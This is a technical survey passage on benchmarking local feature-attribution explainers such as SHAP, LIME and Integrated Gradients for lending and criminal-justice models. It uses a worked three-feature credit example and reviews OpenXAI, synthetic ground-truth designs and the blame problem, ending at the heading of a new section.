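# Benchmarking local explanation methods for models used in fairness-critical decisions

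## Local explanations and how a benchmark scores them

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular person. Lenders, employers and courts use models to score people, for instance on how likely a borrower is to default or a defendant is to reoffend. A local explanation is usually a feature attribution, a list with one number per input feature for how much that feature mattered to the score. A program that produces these lists is called an explainer. Most explainers are post hoc, meaning they run after training on a model that wasn't designed to be readable. A benchmark for explainers is a fixed collection of data, models and measures that researchers use to compare them.

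People want the reasons behind a single score for different purposes. An applicant whom a bank turns down may want to know what to change before applying again, or whether the bank had a fact wrong. US law requires the creditor to give its principal reasons in an adverse action notice. An auditor may want to know whether a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law bars from certain decisions) affected the score. Developers want to catch mistakes, including those that accuracy on held-out data doesn't reveal. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. Explanations of its predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training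 examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

Any reader could see that the words highlighted in the newsgroup posts made no sense as reasons for the classification. Problems are seldom that obvious in a list of credit features. Heavy borrowing and a short credit history are both plausible reasons for a refusal, whichever one the model relied on, so a wrong explanation can look as sensible as a right one. This is the main reason for testing explainers systematically.

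### One applicant, two correct rankings

A made-up credit model with three features is enough to show what explainers compute and where they part. Utilisation is the share of available credit that an applicant already uses, inquiries are recent applications for credit, and history is the number of years for which the applicant has had credit. The model combines them into the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment:

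log-odds of default = 1.0 × utilisation + 0.8 × inquiries − 0.5 × years of history

All three features are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The applicant has near-average utilisation (0.2), many inquiries (1.5) and a very short history (−2). The log-odds are 0.2 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.4, so the probability of default is about 0.92.

One way to measure how much each feature mattered is by its slope, which is the change in the model's output per unit change in the feature. Here the slopes are the coefficients, which are 1.0 for utilisation, 0.8 for inquiries and −0.5 for history, so utilisation ranks first by size and history last. Another way is by its contribution, which is the part of the difference between this person's score and a reference score that the feature accounts for. If the reference is the average applicant, whose log-odds are 0, the contributions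 are 0.2 for utilisation, 1.2 for inquiries and 1.0 for history, so inquiries rank first and utilisation last. History also changes sign, because an extra year would lower the score, while this applicant's short history raised it.

Both lists are correct. The slopes show which feature would shift the score most if it moved by one standard deviation, while the contributions show what put this applicant so far above the average.

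A slope also depends on the feature's units, while a contribution depends on the reference applicant. Measuring utilisation in percentage points changes its slope but leaves its contribution at 0.2. If the reference changes from the average applicant to an approved one with utilisation of −1.5, inquiries of 0.5 and average history, the contributions become 1.7, 0.8 and 1.0. Utilisation then ranks first again, although the model and the applicant being explained are the same.

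*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) named this distinction, calling slopes "local" attributions and contributions "global" attributions. The names are confusing because both kinds explain a single prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adds that the two kinds capture different things and "should be compared separately", which is important advice for benchmarks.

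### How the explainers compute their numbers

The simplest explainer, the plain gradient, takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature at the applicant's own values. For the credit model's log-odds, it returns 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5 for every applicant. On the probability scale, this applicant's slopes shrink by a factor of about 0.92 × 0.08, to roughly 0.076, 0.061 and −0.038, because the probability curve flattens as it nears 1.

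A gradient explanation can mislead where the model's output flattens. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. For an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the explanation gives the feature no importance, although the output would have been 0 if the feature had been 0.

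Gradient x Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In the credit example that gives 0.2, 1.2 and 1.0, which match the contributions only because the average is 0. The method always uses zero as its reference, and the meaning of zero depends on how the analyst scaled the data. If 0 marks the lowest value of each feature, the method compares the applicant with an imaginary person who has the lowest value on everything. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem in images, where a black ball on a white background can never show up as important if black has the value 0.

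SmoothGrad, the method that paper introduced, deals with noise. In an image classifier the derivative for one pixel can swing sharply between two pictures that a person cannot tell apart, so Smilkov and colleagues argued that a local average carries more meaning than the value at a single point. Their method makes n copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, computes the plain gradient on every copy and averages:

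$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here M is the plain gradient and σ sets the amount of noise. Averaging doesn't change the gradient of the credit model's log-odds, because the slopes are the same everywhere. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare with, so they judged their results by eye on a random sample of 200 images, which can't be done with a row of credit data.

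Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is a remedy for the flat-curve problem. It draws a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, collects the gradient at every point along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The resulting numbers add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the one-feature network, the line from 0 to 2 crosses both the steep stretch and the flat one, and the feature gets its full attribution of 1. In the credit model, the method returns 0.2, 1.2 and 1.0. Without the multiplication by (x − x′), it returns the average slope along the line, which for the credit model is again 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5. A single software setting determines which of these two quantities Integrated Gradients returns.

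SHAP reaches contributions by another route. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

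$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

F is the full set of features and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. On the log-odds scale of the credit model, the order in which features are revealed makes no difference. Lundberg and Lee show that for any linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which gives 0.2 for utilisation, 1.2 for inquiries and 1.0 for history. On the probability scale, order does matter. If unknown features are held at their average values, the prediction starts at the average applicant's probability of 0.50. Revealing inquiries first raises it by 0.27, to 0.77, but revealing them last, after utilisation and history, raises it by only 0.15. Averaged over the six possible orders, inquiries get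 0.21, history 0.17 and utilisation 0.03, which together make up the gap between 0.50 and 0.92.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for any given definition of a missing feature, SHAP values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the numbers add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature whose effect grows never loses credit. One can fill in missing values from the whole dataset, or only from people who resemble the applicant on the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two choices agree only when the features are independent, which credit features rarely are. Three features make 8 subsets, but 60 make more than a billion billion, so software estimates SHAP values from a sample of subsets, which introduces some random error.

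Explainers that use the same reference and scale can still divide credit differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, which are both 0 in the reference and are 1 and 3 in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to the feature with value 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

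Feature ablation, the most direct method, replaces one feature with its reference value, leaves the others unchanged and records how much the output changes. On the log-odds scale this again gives 0.2, 1.2 and 1.0. On the probability scale it gives 0.02, 0.15 and 0.11. These add up to 0.28, a third less than the gap of 0.42, because each replacement happens on the flat part of the curve.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's insides. It invents many variants of the applicant, asks the model to score them, gives the variants closest to the real applicant the most weight, and fits a simple linear model to the scores. The coefficients of that simple model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

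$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where f is the original model, π is a weight that falls off with distance from the applicant x, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, read a LIME coefficient as the effect of a one-unit change with the other features held still, in other words as a slope, and they warn that the reading is unrealistic when features move together.

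*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes the default version of LIME for tabular data. LIME first cuts each feature into four bins of equal frequency. It then samples new cases across all the bins and records only whether each feature falls into the same bin as the applicant's. The linear fit uses these yes-or-no values as inputs. The paper proves that when the model being explained is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the true slope, but the factor differs from feature to feature and depends on the bandwidth, the setting that controls how fast the weights fall off. In one test, the model was 10 times the first feature minus 10 times the second. LIME returned coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and lowering the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature disappear from the explanation.

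For the credit applicant, their formula gives binned LIME values of roughly 0.34, 0.90 and 0.58, assuming normally distributed features and a bandwidth of 1. History now has a positive sign because being in the shortest-history bin raises the score, and the features rank in the same order as their contributions. Without the bins, LIME approximates the slopes.

| Explainer, applied to the log-odds | Utilisation | Inquiries | Years of history |
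|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, without the final multiplication | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| LIME without bins (approximately) | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| LIME with four bins (approximately) | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, standard form | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| SHAP | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
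| Feature ablation | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Even on this model, which is about the easiest there is, the explainers split into groups that disagree. The software rarely makes the choice for the user. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) warn in *Captum*, their paper on a widely used library of explainers, that the quality of Integrated Gradients, SHAP and feature ablation depends on a reference that the user has to pick with care. After surveying the field, Sarpong and Commey argue more strongly that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and that studies should report their assumptions along with their results.

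### The parts of a benchmark

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a good example for learning the parts of a benchmark because it is open, covers lending and criminal justice, and has documented settings. It consists of datasets, trained models, explainers, a random control, a set of metrics and a rule for averaging the results.

OpenXAI includes one synthetic dataset and seven real ones. Two of the real datasets concern health, and the other five concern credit, income and bail. Four of those five recur throughout research on explanations and fairness, as does LendingClub, which is not part of OpenXAI.

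| Dataset | What it contains |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | Demographic details and criminal records of 6,172 defendants, named after a commercial risk score that courts use |
| Adult | Age, sex, race, education and work of 45,222 people, with whether each earns more than $50,000 a year |
| German Credit | Personal and financial details of 1,000 credit applicants, labelled good or bad risks |
| HELOC | Credit-report data on 9,871 homeowners who applied for a credit line secured on their home, with whether they repaid |
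| LendingClub | Loans made through a US online lending platform, with the borrower's finances and whether the loan went bad |

Researchers often use Adult as a proxy for hiring, though it records incomes, not hiring decisions. How well any of these datasets represents a real decision is a separate question. The synthetic dataset has 5,000 cases and 20 features. Its makers chose which features determine the label, so they know in advance what a correct explanation should contain.

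On each dataset, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model of the log-odds like the one in the credit example, and a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The models are not especially accurate. On German Credit, the logistic regression classifies 64% of test cases correctly and the network 61.5%. Low accuracy matters less than it might seem, because an explanation describes how the model produces its outputs, whether or not they are correct. It does mean that the explanations can't be read as facts about credit risk. Salih and colleagues show how much an explanation can depend on the model rather than on the facts. They trained four models of comparable accuracy to recognise people who had had a heart attack. SHAP ranked body mass index last of ten features in two of the models, seventh in another and third in the last.

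The six explainers in OpenXAI are the plain gradient, Gradient x Input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. The quantity each one returns depends on its settings. OpenXAI uses Captum's code for most of them. By default, Captum multiplies Integrated Gradients by the distance from the reference, but OpenXAI turns this off, so the method returns slopes rather than the contributions described in its original paper. OpenXAI also runs LIME without bins and samples only close to the person whose prediction is being explained. With these settings, only SHAP and Gradient x Input return contributions, while the other four return slopes or something close to them.

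The benchmark compares the six methods with a random control, which assigns importance to features by chance and so shows how a worthless explanation would score. On a metric that checks the order of pairs of features, the control gets about half of them right, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance.

OpenXAI has eleven metrics. Six of them compare an explanation with a ground truth, an attribution fixed in advance as correct:

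- Feature agreement is the share of the top K features that the two lists have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it also holds the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two orderings, from −1 to 1.
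- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order.

Suppose the credit applicant's contributions are scored as an explanation, with the slopes as ground truth. The top two features are utilisation and inquiries by slope, but inquiries and history by contribution, so feature agreement at K = 2 is one half. No feature keeps its position, so rank agreement is zero. Only one of the three pairs is in the same order, and the rank correlation is −0.5. Correct contributions therefore score worse on order than the random control would on average. OpenXAI makes a similar comparison when it takes the coefficients of its logistic regressions as ground truth, and SHAP scores low there, as expected.

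Two further metrics, PGI and PGU, need no ground truth. They measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a given input, by perturbing that input. PGI adds a little random noise to the features that the explanation identifies as important and measures how much the predicted probability changes, averaged over 100 noisy copies. PGU does the same for the features identified as unimportant. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

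The last three metrics concern stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. OpenXAI nudges the input by a tiny amount, keeps 100 nudged copies for which the model's decision stays the same, and looks for the worst case. Relative input stability, for example, is the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'}\rVert \,/\, \lVert e_x\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert \,/\, \lVert x\rVert}$$

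where e is the explanation and x′ a nudged copy of x. The other two replace the change in the input with the change in the model's predicted probability or in its internal representation. Lower is better for all three.

A benchmark then has to turn thousands of explanations into one number. OpenXAI computes PGI, PGU and most of the agreement scores for every possible K, the number of features counted as "top", and takes the area under the curve so that nobody has to choose K. It then averages over the first 1,000 test cases of each dataset. Small datasets have fewer, and German Credit has only 200 people in its test set at the default share of one fifth. OpenXAI computes the subgroup gap as the difference in average explanation quality between two groups of people, such as men and women. These averages are useful for choosing between explainers. They are less useful to a particular applicant,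 because an explainer with a good average can still be badly wrong about a minority of cases, and the published score does not identify those cases.

Other benchmarks extend this design. Quantus, an evaluation toolkit, covers six families of metrics, which *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists as faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applies the same faithfulness metrics to images and text and to several kinds of neural network, which shows whether explainers rank similarly across them. *Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues) runs more than 16 explainers through more than 22 small pass-or-fail style tests that allow partial credit. Each test checks for an expected pattern, such as equal importance for two interchangeable features, rather than exact values.

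### Four views of a good explanation

Researchers who build and criticise these benchmarks disagree about what makes an explanation good. Some say a good explanation matches an answer known beforehand, so benchmarks should use data and models for which such an answer exists. Others would change the features that the explanation identifies as important and check whether the model's output changes. A more practical group judges explanations by whether a loan officer, an applicant or an auditor makes better decisions with them than without. Some critics think no benchmark can make post hoc explanations reliable enough for decisions about credit, work or liberty, and would rather have models that people can read directly.

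## The view that explanations should be compared with a known answer

Calling an explanation accurate implies that there is a correct answer to compare it with. Researchers who take this view test explainers on cases where they already know the right attribution. Nobody knows the right attribution for a real neural network that scores loans, so these researchers use simpler models or made-up data and hope that an explainer that passes the test will also work on the real network.

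Supporters think other ways of checking explanations are circular or too indirect. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, points out that comparing explainers with one another rewards agreement even if none of them is right, and that asking experts whether an explanation looks plausible has the same fault. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, argue that if an explanation misdescribes the model, it hardly matters whether people find it helpful. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 other measures, and they blame the poor reliability of many of them on the lack of any outside reference.

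A known answer also defines a perfect score, which is missing from tests that only measure how much the model's output changes. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) notes in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that nobody has established how much change is enough.

Researchers get known answers either from a model simple enough to read or from a dataset they create, in which they decide which features matter. Some studies use human annotations instead, but Carmichael and Scheirer set these aside because they show what people find plausible, which may not be what the model did.

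### Answers taken from a readable model

In a logistic regression, the formula gives the known answer, which can be either the coefficients (the slopes) or the terms (each coefficient times the applicant's value). For the credit applicant, the terms are the contributions of 0.2, 1.2 and 1.0. Agarwal and colleagues use the coefficients in OpenXAI. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the coefficients are the same for every applicant and so describe the model as a whole, and prefers the terms, which differ from person to person. The objection is a little too strong, because a slope does show how the model's output for this applicant would change if a feature changed, even though in a linear model that effect is the same for everyone.

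Linear models don't test an explainer very hard. Carmichael and Scheirer use a wider class, in which the output is a sum of separate terms that each depend on one feature or a few:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Here D_j is the set of features in term j. A term can be a curve of any shape or a small neural network, and its value for a given person is still easy to compute. A term with two or more features is an interaction. SHAP and LIME normally report one number per feature, so their output has no value to compare with an interaction.

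Carmichael and Scheirer's procedure for this, MatchEffects, is easiest to follow on the credit model. Suppose heavy borrowing is more worrying in someone who keeps applying for credit, and the model gains a fourth term, 0.6 × utilisation × inquiries. For this applicant it adds 0.18 to the log-odds. MatchEffects then works as follows:

1. List the model's terms on one side and the explainer's on the other.
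2. Draw a link between any two entries that share a feature.
3. Put everything connected by links, directly or through other entries, into one group.
4. If the two sides of a group contain the same terms, compare them one by one. Otherwise add up each side and compare the totals.

History is in its own group, with a true value of 1.0. Utilisation, inquiries and their interaction form another group, with a true total of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.18 = 1.58. SHAP splits the interaction equally, giving 0.29 to utilisation and 1.29 to inquiries. These add up to 1.58, which counts as a perfect match.

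But so would an explanation that swapped the two numbers. An explainer could even put all the features into one entry and always get a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second number with each result to show how fine the matching was. For each link, they divide the number of features the two entries share by the number that appear in either entry, then average within each group and across groups. The credit example has two links worth 1 and two worth ½ in the first group, and one link worth 1 in the second, so the result is 0.875. For SHAP and LIME, the figure was 0.97 on their COMPAS models and 0.66 on their HELOC models. A good match on HELOC therefore leaves more room for errors that cancel out within a group.

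Explainers' outputs are also in different units, so Carmichael and Scheirer convert them all before comparing them. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so they add back the average value of each true term. LIME returns coefficients on standardised features, so they divide each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation and multiply it by the applicant's value. They criticise earlier studies for skipping this step and treating raw regression coefficients as the right answer for both methods.

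When a term is curved, converting LIME's slope by multiplying it by the feature's value can cause a correct slope to be marked wrong. If a feature enters the model as x² and equals 1, the term contributes 1, but the slope there is 2, so the conversion gives 2.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers on 2,000 randomly generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features and interactions of up to three features. SHAP came closest to the true terms, as expected when the known answer is a contribution, the quantity SHAP estimates. All five explainers' errors grew with the number of features and interactions. The average errors can mislead because explainers often failed to return anything. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features rose because the large formulas it explained were the simpler ones.

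### Scoring the match

A benchmark with a known answer needs a way to measure how close an explanation comes to it. The six agreement scores in OpenXAI come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Krishna, Han and colleagues based them on what practitioners said counts as a disagreement between two explanations, such as opposite signs. The scores don't require either explanation to be right, so a benchmark tests accuracy by replacing one of the two explanations with the known answer.

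The credit applicant's two lists show how four of the scores change with K, the number of top features compared.

| Contributions scored against slopes | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At K = 2, a random ordering would do better on average, with a feature agreement of 2/3 and a rank agreement of 1/3. At K = 3, every explanation has a feature agreement of 1, because both lists contain all three features. OpenXAI combines the scores over every K, so it mixes informative values with values that are the same for every explanation.

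Spearman's correlation uses all the features. One takes the difference in rank for each feature (2, 1 and 1), squares and adds them to get 6, and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{3\,(3^2 - 1)} = -0.5$$

Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the same two lists as vectors, gives a different result of +0.30. Akhavan Rahnama argues that rank-based measures suit tabular data best because people usually see the features sorted by importance, but regards the choice as an open question. A weakness of rank-based measures is that they ignore the size of contributions, so swapping two features with contributions of 1.21 and 1.20 lowers the score as much as swapping two with contributions of 1.2 and 0.2.

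These scores don't distinguish an explanation that is wrong from one that measures something other than the known answer. In published results on HELOC, for example, SHAP ranks near the bottom when coefficients are the known answer and at the top when additive terms are.

### Answers planted in synthetic data

Testing explainers only on readable models leaves out the neural networks that people most want explained. Researchers can include them by using synthetic data. They write a rule that produces the labels from a few chosen features, train any model on the data, and check whether the explainer finds those features. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues used this approach in XAI-Bench, released in 2021, to test explainers including LIME and SHAP.

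Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised the main objection to this view in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Their paper concerns graph neural networks, which classify networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Researchers in that field often plant a small pattern of nodes that determines the label and expect the explainer to find it. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises several ways in which this test can fail. A network that has to distinguish pattern A from pattern B can detect only B and assign everything else to A by default, through the constant terms in its formula. An explainer that doesn't find A is then not mistaken, because the network doesn't use A. A poorly trained network may not have learned the pattern at all. A trivial rule, such as naming the nearest nodes, can also recover the planted pattern and score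 well even though it has no connection to how the network works.

The planted answer may not be the only pattern that predicts the label. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examines a popular test in which the planted pattern is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The square or the triangle alone predicted the label about as well as the whole house. A network could rely on just one of them, and an explanation that named the whole house would then match the known answer but be wrong about the network.

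Agarwal and colleagues apply the objection to tabular data, especially XAI-Bench. Suppose the label depends only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C and B with D. A model can base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D would then have zero feature agreement with the known answer, A and B. In lending, C might be a postcode that stands in for something else about the applicant, and an auditor would want an explanation to reveal that the model relies on it. A model may also give weight to a feature with no link to the label, called a suppressor variable, because it helps cancel noise in another feature.

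Faber and colleagues still saw a use for planted answers, and built three new synthetic benchmarks to avoid the problems they had found. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) followed with a generator meant to avoid the same problems, and OpenXAI has one for tabular data, SynthGauss.

SynthGauss tries to leave the model no choice but to use the planted features. With OpenXAI's settings of 20 features and ten clusters, it goes through these steps:

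1. Place the centres of the ten clusters far apart, each one 6 units from zero along a different feature.
2. Draw cases around each centre from a normal distribution in which every feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.
3. For each cluster, draw a mask that switches each feature on with a probability of 25%, so that about five of the 20 features matter. Then draw a weight between −1 and 1 for each feature.
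4. Compute each label from the weighted sum of the features that are switched on, passed through a function such as the sigmoid.

The mask is the ground truth for every case in the cluster, and the weights rank the features by importance. Since the features vary independently within a cluster, one set of features should not be able to stand in for another. The cluster centres are about 8.5 standard deviations apart, so the clusters hardly overlap and it is clear which mask applies to each case.

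Agarwal and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the features are independent, the clusters are well separated and each cluster has a single correct answer, then the most accurate model will follow that answer. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model used the wrong features in some cluster, or the right ones in the wrong order, one could build a more accurate model that used the right features in the right order.

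Agarwal and colleagues assert the last step of the proof without justifying it. On a finite set of cases, two models can be equally accurate and still weight the features differently. The theorem also covers only the most accurate model, although they describe it elsewhere as a guarantee for "any accurate model". Their own models classify 81.76% (logistic regression) and 90.32% (neural network) of the synthetic test cases correctly. The logistic regression couldn't match the planted answers anyway, because it has one set of coefficients and the ten clusters have ten different sets of weights. For their logistic regressions, Agarwal and colleagues report agreement scores using the coefficients as ground truth, which avoids the problem by going back to a readable model.

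Akhavan Rahnama plotted a small version of the data and found clusters whose official answer gave a feature no importance even though the trained network's nearest decision boundary depended on it. A model has to identify which cluster a case belongs to before it can apply the right weights, and it may need features that the mask has switched off to do so. If a lender's data contained a cluster of students and a cluster of pensioners, and age made no difference within either, a model would still use age to tell the groups apart. An explainer that measured contributions relative to the average applicant could then reasonably attribute some of the prediction to age. For the same reason, the features are independent only within each cluster, while the theorem formally requires independence across the whole dataset.

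Even where the guarantee holds, it requires much less realistic data. Older applicants tend to have longer credit histories, people with higher incomes tend to have higher credit limits, and real borrowers don't fall into ten well-separated groups. Explainers also have the most trouble with correlated features, since SHAP values, for example, depend on how the software fills in the features it treats as unknown. SynthGauss largely removes that difficulty, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well an explainer handles data with many correlated features.

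### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama gives a general name, the blame problem, to what Faber and colleagues had noticed. When an explanation does badly on a test, nobody can tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. With planted data, the explainer may have misrepresented the model, or the model may have learned something other than the planted rule. Akhavan Rahnama finds versions of this problem in tests that perturb the input, scramble the model's weights or use human subjects, and concludes that only answers taken from readable models avoid it. Those answers come from the model being explained, so any mismatch must be the explainer's fault.

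This holds only if the explainer and the known answer measure the same quantity. Otherwise, the benchmark itself is a third possible cause of a low score, as in the credit example, where correct contributions scored low.

Akhavan Rahnama also admits several limits. Each class of model needs its own definition of the right answer, and the result depends heavily on the choice of similarity measure. The most serious limit is that explainers are meant for models people can't read, and no test on a readable model, such as a logistic regression, can prove that an explainer works on a deep network. Akhavan Rahnama describes this difficulty as a contradiction: if one could extract the true attribution from a black box, it would not be a black box, and nobody would need the explainer.

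Carmichael and Scheirer have a partial reply. Neural networks usually contain more interactions than the additive models in their tests, and interactions of higher order, so an explainer that gets the additive models wrong gives little reason for confidence on neural networks. That seems right, but it makes readable models useful mainly for ruling explainers out. They remain a poor way to certify an explainer for use on a lender's neural network.

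### Two designs from 2026

Researchers have continued to build both kinds of test. Katakam, of the credit-information company Credit Karma, published a controlled benchmark together with a new explainer, AGOP-IxG, which is a variant of Gradient x Input. It uses gradients from across the training set to find the directions in which the model's scores vary most, then filters each applicant's gradient to emphasise those directions and discard the weakest ones. It then multiplies the result by the applicant's distance from the average.

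The benchmark has three synthetic tasks, each with 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, five features determine the class through a weighted sum. In the sparse task, five features act through sines, squares and a product. The interaction task uses six features, mostly in products such as x₀x₁. The other features are noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and repeated the whole procedure, including generating the data, with four random seeds. The table gives the average rank correlation with the planted answer and the share of importance that each method put on noise features.

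| Explainer | Rank correlation: linear | Sparse | Interaction | Share on noise: linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |
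| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |

LIME does well on the linear task. It scores higher than SHAP and slightly lower than AGOP-IxG, but both differences are about as large as the variation between seeds. It does much worse when the rule is nonlinear. On the interaction task, it puts 63% of the importance on noise features, compared with 70% if importance were spread evenly over all 20 features. The best rank correlations on the two nonlinear tasks are only slightly above 0.5.

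The low scores may not mean that the explainers are inaccurate. The planted answers come from the rule that generated the data, and the networks may not have learned that rule. They classified 92.1%, 85.1% and 84.0% of test cases correctly. Katakam attributes the shortfall on the two nonlinear tasks to random noise in the labels, since the network got every training case right. But a network that reproduces noisy labels perfectly has memorised some of the noise, and it may well use the noise features to do so. If it does, an explainer that correctly reports this gets a lower score, while one that filters out weak directions gets a higher one.

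Katakam recognises part of the problem and scores only the cases that the network classified correctly, because it may have used different features for the others. But the same network, with the same memorised noise, also produced the correct answers. The benchmark therefore can't show whether AGOP-IxG leads on the noise measure because it describes the network better or because it matches the planted rule more closely than the network does.

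For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam computes the planted answer as the slope of the true rule times the feature's value. A feature that enters the rule as x² and equals 1 therefore gets a score of 2 before rescaling, whereas Carmichael and Scheirer would give it 1.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues propose a design that avoids the blame problem without needing a readable model. Their synthetic data has three features, each of which can take only evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, in steps of one hundredth. The label is positive when

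$$0.5\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

They trained a neural network on about 4 million such cases. To get the right answer for a case, they ignore the formula and ask the network. They lower one feature by one step, leave the others alone and record the change in the output:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})$$

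The lowered value appeared in the network's training data, so it cannot be mistaken for an impossible case. The answer describes the network whether or not it learned the intended rule.

Each explanation is scored by its similarity to the known answer. Both are expressed as each feature's share of a total, and the smaller of the two shares is summed across features, so 1 is a perfect match. The plain gradient scored 0.980. LORE, which explains a prediction with rules drawn from similar cases, came next with 0.784, followed by Integrated Gradients (0.642), DeepLIFT (0.636), SHAP (0.601) and LIME (0.560). DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input.

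Much of this pattern arises because the methods measure different quantities, though Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see the results as evidence of significant limitations in current explainers. The change in output from one small step is essentially a slope, so the plain gradient was bound to do well. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP, as configured here, measure contributions from a reference of zero. On the credit example, correct contributions scored against correct slopes get a similarity of 0.65, so scores of around 0.6 do not necessarily indicate an error.

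An answer based on small steps also has the plain gradient's known weakness. Where the network is confident and its output is flat, lowering a feature by one hundredth barely changes the output, even if that feature was the reason for the confidence. The method works just as well outside the benchmark, so a lender who accepts a one-step change as the right answer doesn't need an explainer to approximate it. The lender can take one inquiry off a real applicant's record and run the model again to see the result.

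## The view that explanations should be tested on the model's behaviour

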